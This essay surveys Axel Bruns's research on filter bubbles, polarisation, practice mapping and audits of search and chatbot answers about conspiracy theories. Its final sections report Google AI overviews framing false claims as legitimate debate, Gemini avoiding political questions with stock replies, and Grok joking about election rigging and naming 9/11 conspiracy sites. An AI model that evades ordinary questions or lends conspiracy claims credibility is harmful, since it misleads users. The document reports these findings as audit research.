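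Kalpokas also accuses Bruns of attacking a straw man. Bruns argues that people do not choose their Facebook friends for their politics, so the software has no group of political allies to favour. Kalpokas replies that the software only has to learn over time what a person likes, whoever their friends are. He adds that politicians can exploit a group that formed around something other than politics.

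There is now some direct evidence on this from X (Twitter until 2023). X offers a chronological feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, and an algorithmic feed that reorders those posts and adds others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) compared the first 100 posts in each feed for several hundred American users in 2023. For Democrats, conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. For Republicans and independents, the shares were 52.4% and 54.2%.

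Democrats on X thus saw very little from conservatives, which fits poorly with the idea that people's networks are politically mixed, at least among active users of a very political platform. But their own choice of accounts to follow was enough to produce this imbalance, and the algorithm slightly reduced it. The algorithm did, however, favour activists from the user's own side over those from the other. Overall, the figures support Bruns's view of what the software does more than his view of people's networks.

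### Knowing the enemy

Bruns argues that the filter that matters most is the one "in our heads". Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2011 that visitors to white supremacist sites were more likely than ordinary news readers to visit the *New York Times*. Bruns explains that committed partisans want to know what their enemies think so that they can attack it. They encounter opposing views but are not open to persuasion. Fact-checks can fail for a related reason, because a conspiracy theorist takes a denial from the people he suspects as confirmation.

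The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen would still call this an echo chamber. As Hartmann and colleagues summarise his definition, a group is an echo chamber when it has discredited outsiders, so its members hear other voices but do not trust them. Bruns describes almost exactly this behaviour but refuses to call it an echo chamber. His evidence shows that hostile partisans are not isolated, but it does not count against Nguyen's version, which Hartmann and colleagues found researchers had hardly studied.

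### Can ranking make people angrier?

Bruns reasons that if people still encounter opposing views while polarisation worsens, isolation cannot be the cause. He cites a study by Levi Boxell and colleagues, which found that between 1996 and 2016 polarisation in the United States grew more among the groups least likely to use the internet than among those most likely to. He suspects that politicians and journalists like the idea of the filter bubble because it lets them avoid asking why people have stopped listening to them. He still wants platforms to remove extremists, act against hate speech and disinformation, and cooperate with researchers, but he regards the rise of hyperpartisan and illiberal movements as fundamentally "a societal problem".

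The evidence about isolation is not enough to support this conclusion. Even if algorithms do not isolate people, the way they rank posts could still make people more hostile or change their opinions. For example, a feed full of the other side's most obnoxious posts would not isolate users but could make them angrier.

For a while, the evidence on ranking also supported Bruns's view. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed and detected no effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. In a related experiment, Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded content that people saw on Facebook and also found no measurable effect on their attitudes.

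Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, got a different result by targeting hostile content directly. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and had them install a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds. A language model checked each political post for eight kinds of partisan or antidemocratic sentiment, such as support for violence or opposition to bipartisanship, and the researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts down in some users' feeds and added extra ones to others'. Each group had its own control group with unchanged feeds.

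Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100, before and after the experiment. Compared with the control groups, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with at least three years of change in how Americans feel about the other party. But the margins of error were wide enough that the true effects could be close to zero, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment, so the change may not have lasted.

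Gauthier and colleagues tested the algorithm X was actually using. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among those who had been using the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm moved to the right on several current issues. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Their feelings towards the two parties did not measurably change.

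Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably because the algorithm leads users to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after they leave the algorithmic feed. This may also explain why the experiments on Meta's platforms found no effect, since those users had already spent years with an algorithm. But Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different from other users to begin with.

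Neither team showed that X seals people off, so Bruns's case against enclosure still stands, but their findings weaken his claim that technology is a distraction. Piccardi and colleagues found that a ranking they designed themselves can change hostility, while Gauthier and colleagues found that X's own ranking changed opinions but not hostility. The finding about activists is a particular problem for Bruns, because he defines an echo chamber by whom people choose to follow, and the software influenced that choice. The effects are modest, and he could reasonably say that a country's economy or party system matters more, though a company can change its ranking far more quickly than a country can change either of those.

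### The "age of anger" and the under-16s ban

Bruns had not softened his view by August 2026, when he wrote about public anger for the website 360info. In *Some Reflections on the 'Age of Anger', for 360info* (Bruns, 2026), he calls it "easy, lazy and entirely wrong" to blame the internet, smartphones, social media or AI for this anger. He writes that a typical 20-year-old in Australia has grown up with unaffordable housing, wars, COVID lockdowns and political inaction on the climate, and would be anxious and angry with or without a phone.

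Bruns does think that communication technology has worsened information overload, which is the opposite of isolation. People can now get World Health Organization reports on a pandemic, news coverage of those reports and conspiracy theorists' videos about them, all at once, and they have neither the time nor the expertise to tell which to believe. The overload makes them anxious, and blaming a scapegoat offers relief. He adds that social media and mainstream media both encourage this because they profit from keeping people's attention.

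That is a reasonable account of how conspiracy theories spread, but it gives technology a bigger part than he allows in his opening. If constant connection overloads people and the overload makes them angry, technology is partly to blame. And if platforms profit from scapegoating, how they rank posts matters, yet he does not discuss the experiments on X.

Bruns's most immediate target is Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025. Supporters of such bans draw heavily on *The Anxious Generation* (2024) by the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that teenagers' mental health deteriorated in the early 2010s because their social lives moved onto smartphones. Haidt also argues for acting collectively, because parents who keep only their own child off social media may cut that child off from friends, whereas a rule for everyone avoids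 this.

Bruns calls the ban "doomed" and says the Murdoch press cynically manufactured the panic behind it. He describes Haidt's book as "roundly debunked", linking to a review in *Nature* in which the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that the science did not support Haidt's causal claims. That is a serious criticism, but one review does not settle the matter. Neither does Bruns's work on filter bubbles, since Haidt is mainly concerned with depression and anxiety, not with whether teenagers see opposing political views.

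As evidence, Bruns links to an Al Jazeera report of 3 August 2026 on a study that found the ban was failing. A ban can fail because children get round it, or because children who stay off social media feel no better. Only the second would support his view that the ban misunderstands why young people are anxious, and less than nine months is a short time to tell whether they feel better.

Bruns would rather governments dealt with what young people are anxious about, and taught everyone to cope better with the flood of information. The full text, which Policy Circle reprinted as *Breaking through infoglut*, calls for more teaching of media literacy, science and how government works, from primary school to adult education. He names Finland's media literacy strategy and Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education as models. He expects the work to take a generation, and says Australia will need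 to invest substantially more in education just to stop media literacy from declining in the short term.

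## Polarisation, search engines and AI: the Laureate Fellowship and ADM+S

Bruns had argued that isolation online does not explain why politics has become more hostile. In July 2021 the ARC awarded him a Laureate Fellowship worth A$3,518,080 over five years to study what does. *ADM+S researcher awarded Australian Laureate Fellowship* (ADM+S, 2021) quotes him complaining that people still looked for the drivers of polarisation "in all the wrong places", by which he meant platform algorithms. In his CV, he calls the award the first Laureate Fellowship in media and communication. The fellowship began in 2022, and published end dates vary between 2026 and 2027. A five-year project that started partway through 2022 would run into 2027.

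The project compares Australia, the United States, Britain, Germany, Denmark and Switzerland. The Australian Research Council's *2021 Laureate Profile* promises a framework with "four key dimensions" of polarisation. These are most likely the four areas Bruns listed when he won the award: news coverage, audience engagement, public discourse and social networks (whom people connect with). He wanted to study each area separately, which makes sense because a country's newspapers can take opposite sides while their readers still get on with each other.

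### When disagreement turns destructive

Democracies need disagreement, so it isn't enough to measure how far apart people are. Katharina Esau, a researcher on Bruns's team, led the work on telling harmful polarisation from the ordinary kind. In *Destructive polarization in digital communication contexts*, Esau, Choucair and colleagues (2025) complain that scholars mix up different types of polarisation, which makes it easier to blame technology without much thought. They propose five symptoms of destructive polarisation:

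- communication between the sides breaks down;
- people discredit and dismiss information;
- they erase the complexities of an issue;
- extreme voices get more attention and space;
- people use emotions to exclude others.

Suppose the dam that Ana and her friends oppose has split their town in half. Both sides are angry, and hardly anyone changes their mind. But they go to the same public meetings and argue over the same hydrologist's report, and the opponents admit that farmers downstream would benefit. A survey of people's positions would show the town to be as polarised as it could be, yet the town has none of the five symptoms. The anger would become a symptom only if people used it to drive others out of the discussion. In the title of a talk, Bruns calls this healthy kind of conflict "constructive agonism", where agonism is the idea that politics is a conflict between opponents who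 accept each other's right to take part.

If the dam's opponents ban a man from their meetings because he has threatened its engineers, they cut off communication with him, which is one symptom of damaging polarisation. But the team does not treat one symptom as proof, and it accepts that people may refuse to engage with violent extremists. The damage comes from several symptoms together, once they create fixed divisions between the two sides.

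This is a sensible rule, but it leaves open how many symptoms a debate must have and how severe they must be. Bruns had criticised research on echo chambers for similar vagueness. The symptoms are also hard to apply when one side is more at fault. If the dam's supporters circulate a forged report, the opponents should dismiss it, but a researcher who counted dismissals without checking the facts would blame both sides.

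Esau (2025) has since recommended "deliberative reciprocity and inclusive listening" as remedies in *The Quality of Connections*. This roughly means that people answer each other's arguments and listen to those they might otherwise ignore.

### Finding the sides

Researchers need to know which groups are arguing before they can look for these symptoms, and Bruns doubts that there is one public. In a 2023 article, he argued that "the" public sphere, a single space where citizens debate common concerns, has given way to a network of publics. These publics vary greatly in size, form around issues, communities or personal contacts, and overlap because people belong to several at once. Bruns criticised the older idea again in a talk at the DMRC's 2026 summer school.

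Researchers usually look for groups on social media by linking accounts that interact and using software to find clusters. This can go badly wrong in a polarised debate. If the members of two camps repost their friends and attack their enemies, the attacks count as connections too, and the software may put everyone in one cluster. Bruns, Kasianenko and colleagues named their 2024 article, *Untangling the Furball*, after the shapeless tangles that result, and admit to having published some themselves.

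They propose practice mapping instead, which links accounts that behave alike, whether or not they ever interact. It starts with a list of what each account did. As a small invented example, take three accounts that share links to three news sources:

| | Source X | Source Y | Source Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Account 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Account 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Each row is a vector, which here just means an ordered list of numbers. Bruns and his co-authors compare vectors using cosine similarity. For each pair of accounts, they multiply the numbers in each column, add up the results, and divide by the product of the two vectors' lengths. (A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.) For accounts 1 and 2 this gives

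(3×2 + 1×0 + 0×1) / (√10 × √5) = 6 / 7.07 ≈ 0.85.

Accounts 1 and 3 have no source in common, so they score 0. Accounts 2 and 3 share only source Z and score about 0.45. The next step removes links that score below a chosen threshold. A threshold of 0.6 leaves only the link between accounts 1 and 2, while 0.4 would also keep the link between accounts 2 and 3, connecting all three accounts. Finally, the Louvain algorithm groups accounts with strong links to each other into clusters.

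Real vectors are much longer, because every combination of an action and a target has its own column. Reposting a minister and mentioning her are therefore separate columns. In the article's model, two camps of five accounts repost only their friends and mention only their enemies. Two accounts in the same camp score 0.89 and two in opposite camps score 0, so the method separates camps that an ordinary map would merge. Researchers can add columns for hashtags, links or the time of day.

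Bruns and colleagues also suggest dividing each account's numbers by their total, so that a busy account can match a quiet one. This makes no difference with cosine similarity, which already ignores how active an account is, but it would matter with some other measures. They need to remove the least active accounts, because two people who each posted twice may match by chance. Removing them also saves a lot of computing, as even 1,000 accounts make about 500,000 pairs to compare.

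Their first real case was Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. They took tweets with the hashtag #robodebt from late 2016 to mid-2023, kept accounts with at least 100 retweets and mentions, and set the threshold at 0.6. The ordinary map was a dense tangle, but the practice map showed four clusters. One consisted of early activists who retweeted their own leaders and lobbied politicians and the welfare agency. Another attacked the conservative government and retweeted Labor and union accounts; its activity stagnated after Labor won the 2022 election. A third grew as a royal commission held hearings on the scheme, and the smallest seemed closer to the unions than to Labor.

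They used the E-I index, which Bruns had also recommended for testing echo chambers, to measure how inward-looking each cluster was. The early activists scored about −0.5, meaning that roughly three-quarters of their interactions stayed within the cluster. The two later clusters scored near or above +0.5, so they interacted mostly with outsiders. This fits the history, since activists have to organise among themselves when they start a campaign, and people who join later find many others already talking.

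The clusters are plausible, but Robodebt is a poor test of whether the method can find opposing sides, because all four clusters were critical of the scheme or of the government behind it. Some of the differences may also reflect timing, as people who joined in 2022 had different ministers and hearings to tweet about. The method also counts a mention the same whether it is praise or abuse, so a minister's fans and enemies look more alike if both mention her constantly. Bruns and colleagues accept that somebody has to interpret the clusters, and that it would take interviews or similar work to learn whether a cluster's members think of themselves as a community.

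### The Voice referendum

The 2023 referendum on the Voice to Parliament was a better test. The government proposed amending the constitution to create a body through which Indigenous Australians could advise parliament, and about 60% of voters said no. Bruns said in 2024 that his team had developed practice mapping as part of its work on this debate.

In 2026, Bruns and six colleagues, including Esau and Kateryna Kasianenko, published a study in *Network Science* that applies the method to public debate on Facebook about the Voice. The journal's reviewers prompted the team to try other similarity thresholds and combinations of behaviour. According to Bruns, the results supported the team's chosen settings. The check was necessary because a different threshold can change the groups, as it did with the three accounts above. The results support those settings only for this dataset, so researchers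 who study another debate will have to repeat the check.

The article's title calls practice mapping "a step towards the detection" of destructive polarisation, which is about right. The map can show that two groups share different things, but not whether either is dismissing evidence or shutting people out. Researchers have to study what people wrote to find that out, and the team is still analysing the themes of the debate. The No campaign's slogan, "If you don't know, vote no", which Bruns used to name his 2024 talk, illustrates the difficulty. Opponents of the slogan can say that it excused voters from finding out, and so encouraged them to dismiss information. Its defenders can say that people should be cautious about changing a constitution they may never change back. Counting the accounts that shared the slogan cannot settle this disagreement. The dataset also leaves out private conversations,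 where many people probably made up their minds.

In September 2026, Bruns presented a more ambitious project by the team, an attempt to map discussion of the 2025 Australian election across Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and YouTube. He describes it in posts collected under *Social Media Network Mapping* (Bruns, 2026). People now discuss politics on so many platforms that studying only one gives a partial picture. Part of the data came from the Meta Content Library, so the team had to work within the restrictions that Bruns has criticised.

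### An "America problem"

A perspective article published in *Nature Communications* in September 2026 seems to support the fellowship's plan to compare six countries. Max Falkenberg of King's College London led the article. Bruns was one of 20 co-authors and says his contribution drew on the team's work on destructive polarisation. In *Global political polarisation narratives skewed by America problem review suggests*, the press office of City St George's, the London university where the senior author works, summarised the argument that researchers rely too heavily on studies of the United States and that governments elsewhere may copy solutions that do not suit them.

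The best example is a pair of experiments in which people deactivated their Facebook accounts. This reduced polarisation in the United States but increased it in Bosnia-Herzegovina, apparently because Facebook gave people there contact with other ethnic groups that they lacked offline.

The example partly supports Bruns, who has long said that the causes of polarisation lie in society, because the same platform had opposite effects in two different societies. But leaving Facebook made a difference in both countries, so the technology played some part. The experiments on X that count against him were also American, and their results may not hold in Australia. His own project is open to some of the same criticism, because its six countries are all rich Western democracies and none has a recent history like Bosnia's.

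### Asking Google the same question in different words

Bruns's work on search engines belongs mainly to ADM+S, where he led the News and Media focus area when he won the fellowship. In the centre's Australian Search Experience project, volunteers installed a browser plug-in that ran a set list of searches and sent the results to the researchers. Tobias Krafft's team had done much the same in Germany. Because every volunteer's browser ran the same searches, differences in the results must come from something other than the wording, such as the user's location or search history, or changes in the results between searches.

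A newer study from the project, led by Kasianenko with eight co-authors including Bruns, varied the questions instead. *Media International Australia* published it in 2026, and Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam describe the findings in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*. For a week in January 2026, the team collected the first page of Google results on two topics. One was "chemtrails", the belief that the trails behind aircraft are part of a secret programme to alter the weather or climate. The other was the "15-minute city", a planning idea that conspiracy theorists see as a plot to monitor and control residents. For each topic, the team compared general searches with searches that a believer might make, such as "15 minute city segregation". Bruns measured how similar the sets of results were, using an approach like the one in practice mapping.

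The believers' wording produced noticeably different AI overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its links. Most rejected the conspiracy theory, but often by calling it misinformation without explaining why it was wrong. The overviews on chemtrails rarely mentioned the theory. Of those on 15-minute cities, 12.5% presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. Some of the ordinary links also led to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories.

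Kasianenko and colleagues write that some overviews "actively promoted" conspiracy beliefs, which seems too strong for the example they give. For the search "15 minute cities versus smart cities control", Google's overview described how the two ideas overlap and critics' focus on control and surveillance. Surveillance is a reasonable worry in cities full of sensors, and the search itself included the word "control". Google told the researchers that its overviews try to match web content to the words people type, and that the vast majority are accurate. The first part of that reply largely concedes the researchers' point that a suspicious question can produce a more suspicious answer.

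Here, the answers differ because people who already believe something word their questions differently, whereas Pariser feared that Google would tailor its answers to the person. This fits Bruns's view that the most important filter is in people's heads, but Google still decides how far its summary accepts the question's assumptions. Kasianenko and her co-authors think Google could do better, since it demoted chemtrail results after researchers criticised it in 2015, and they want similar protection against newer conspiracy theories.

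### Chatbots and the casually curious

Katherine FitzGerald, a doctoral student at the DMRC, led a similar study of chatbots with Bruns and four others, *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026). Between 30 October and 16 December 2024, they questioned seven chatbots (two versions of ChatGPT, two modes of Grok, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity). The researchers posed as someone "casually curious" about nine conspiracy theories. Five were old, such as the claim that the American government was behind 9/11, and four were linked to recent news, such as the claim that Donald Trump had staged an attempt on his own life. They asked between 5 and 15 questions about each theory, some neutral ("Who killed JFK?") and some leading ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?").

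In a preprint, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) had reported that all the chatbots tended to describe the theories and counter them with facts, Perplexity most consistently. Gemini avoided 36 of the questions, mostly on political topics, by giving stock replies. Grok's "Fun Mode" performed worst. When asked whether Trump had rigged the 2024 election, it joked that the truth, "much like dark matter", remained elusive. Grok also named websites that promote 9/11 theories, though it noted that experts dispute them.

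Leading questions made surprisingly little difference. The chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones. But the researchers asked each question only once and did not press the chatbots, as a determined believer might.

The chatbots' answers depended more on the topic. They gave firm answers about 9/11 and Barack Obama's birthplace, and often expressed disapproval when a question was racist. On the assassination of John F. Kennedy, they much more readily treated several theories as possible. The researchers infer that companies protect themselves against accusations of racism and deal with the best-known theories one at a time.

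That is possible, but they could see only the answers, not how the companies trained the models. The published article offers another explanation for the Kennedy result, that the training data probably includes sixty years of books, films and forum posts about the assassination. The finding about racism also depends partly on judging when a chatbot disapproved of a question, and the two people classifying the answers agreed least on this category.

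Whether the Kennedy answers were a failure is also debatable. In the preprint, FitzGerald and colleagues accept that some questions about the assassination remain open, which gives a chatbot some reason to be non-committal. They respond that people who believe one conspiracy theory are more likely to believe others, so even a harmless-looking one can lead people to more. But a general distrust of governments could explain why someone believes several theories, without one leading to another.

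They want chatbots to recognise the way conspiracy theorists ask questions, whatever the subject, and to push back firmly. They do not want companies to respond by adding Kennedy to a list of forbidden topics, because no list can keep up with new theories. They are less sure how chatbots should push back, since a refusal might send the user to a more obliging chatbot and a blunt correction might strengthen the user's belief. They call this second danger, known as the backfire effect, "well established" in one place in the preprint and "now disputed" in another. They also cite some encouraging evidence from Thomas Costello and colleagues, who found that long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the effect lasted more than two months.

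Companies have since replaced the models in the study, so its ranking of chatbots is out of date. FitzGerald, Bruns and the others expected this and called for continual audits in more languages, covering theories from outside the United States. They also suggested that language models could help classify the answers under human supervision.
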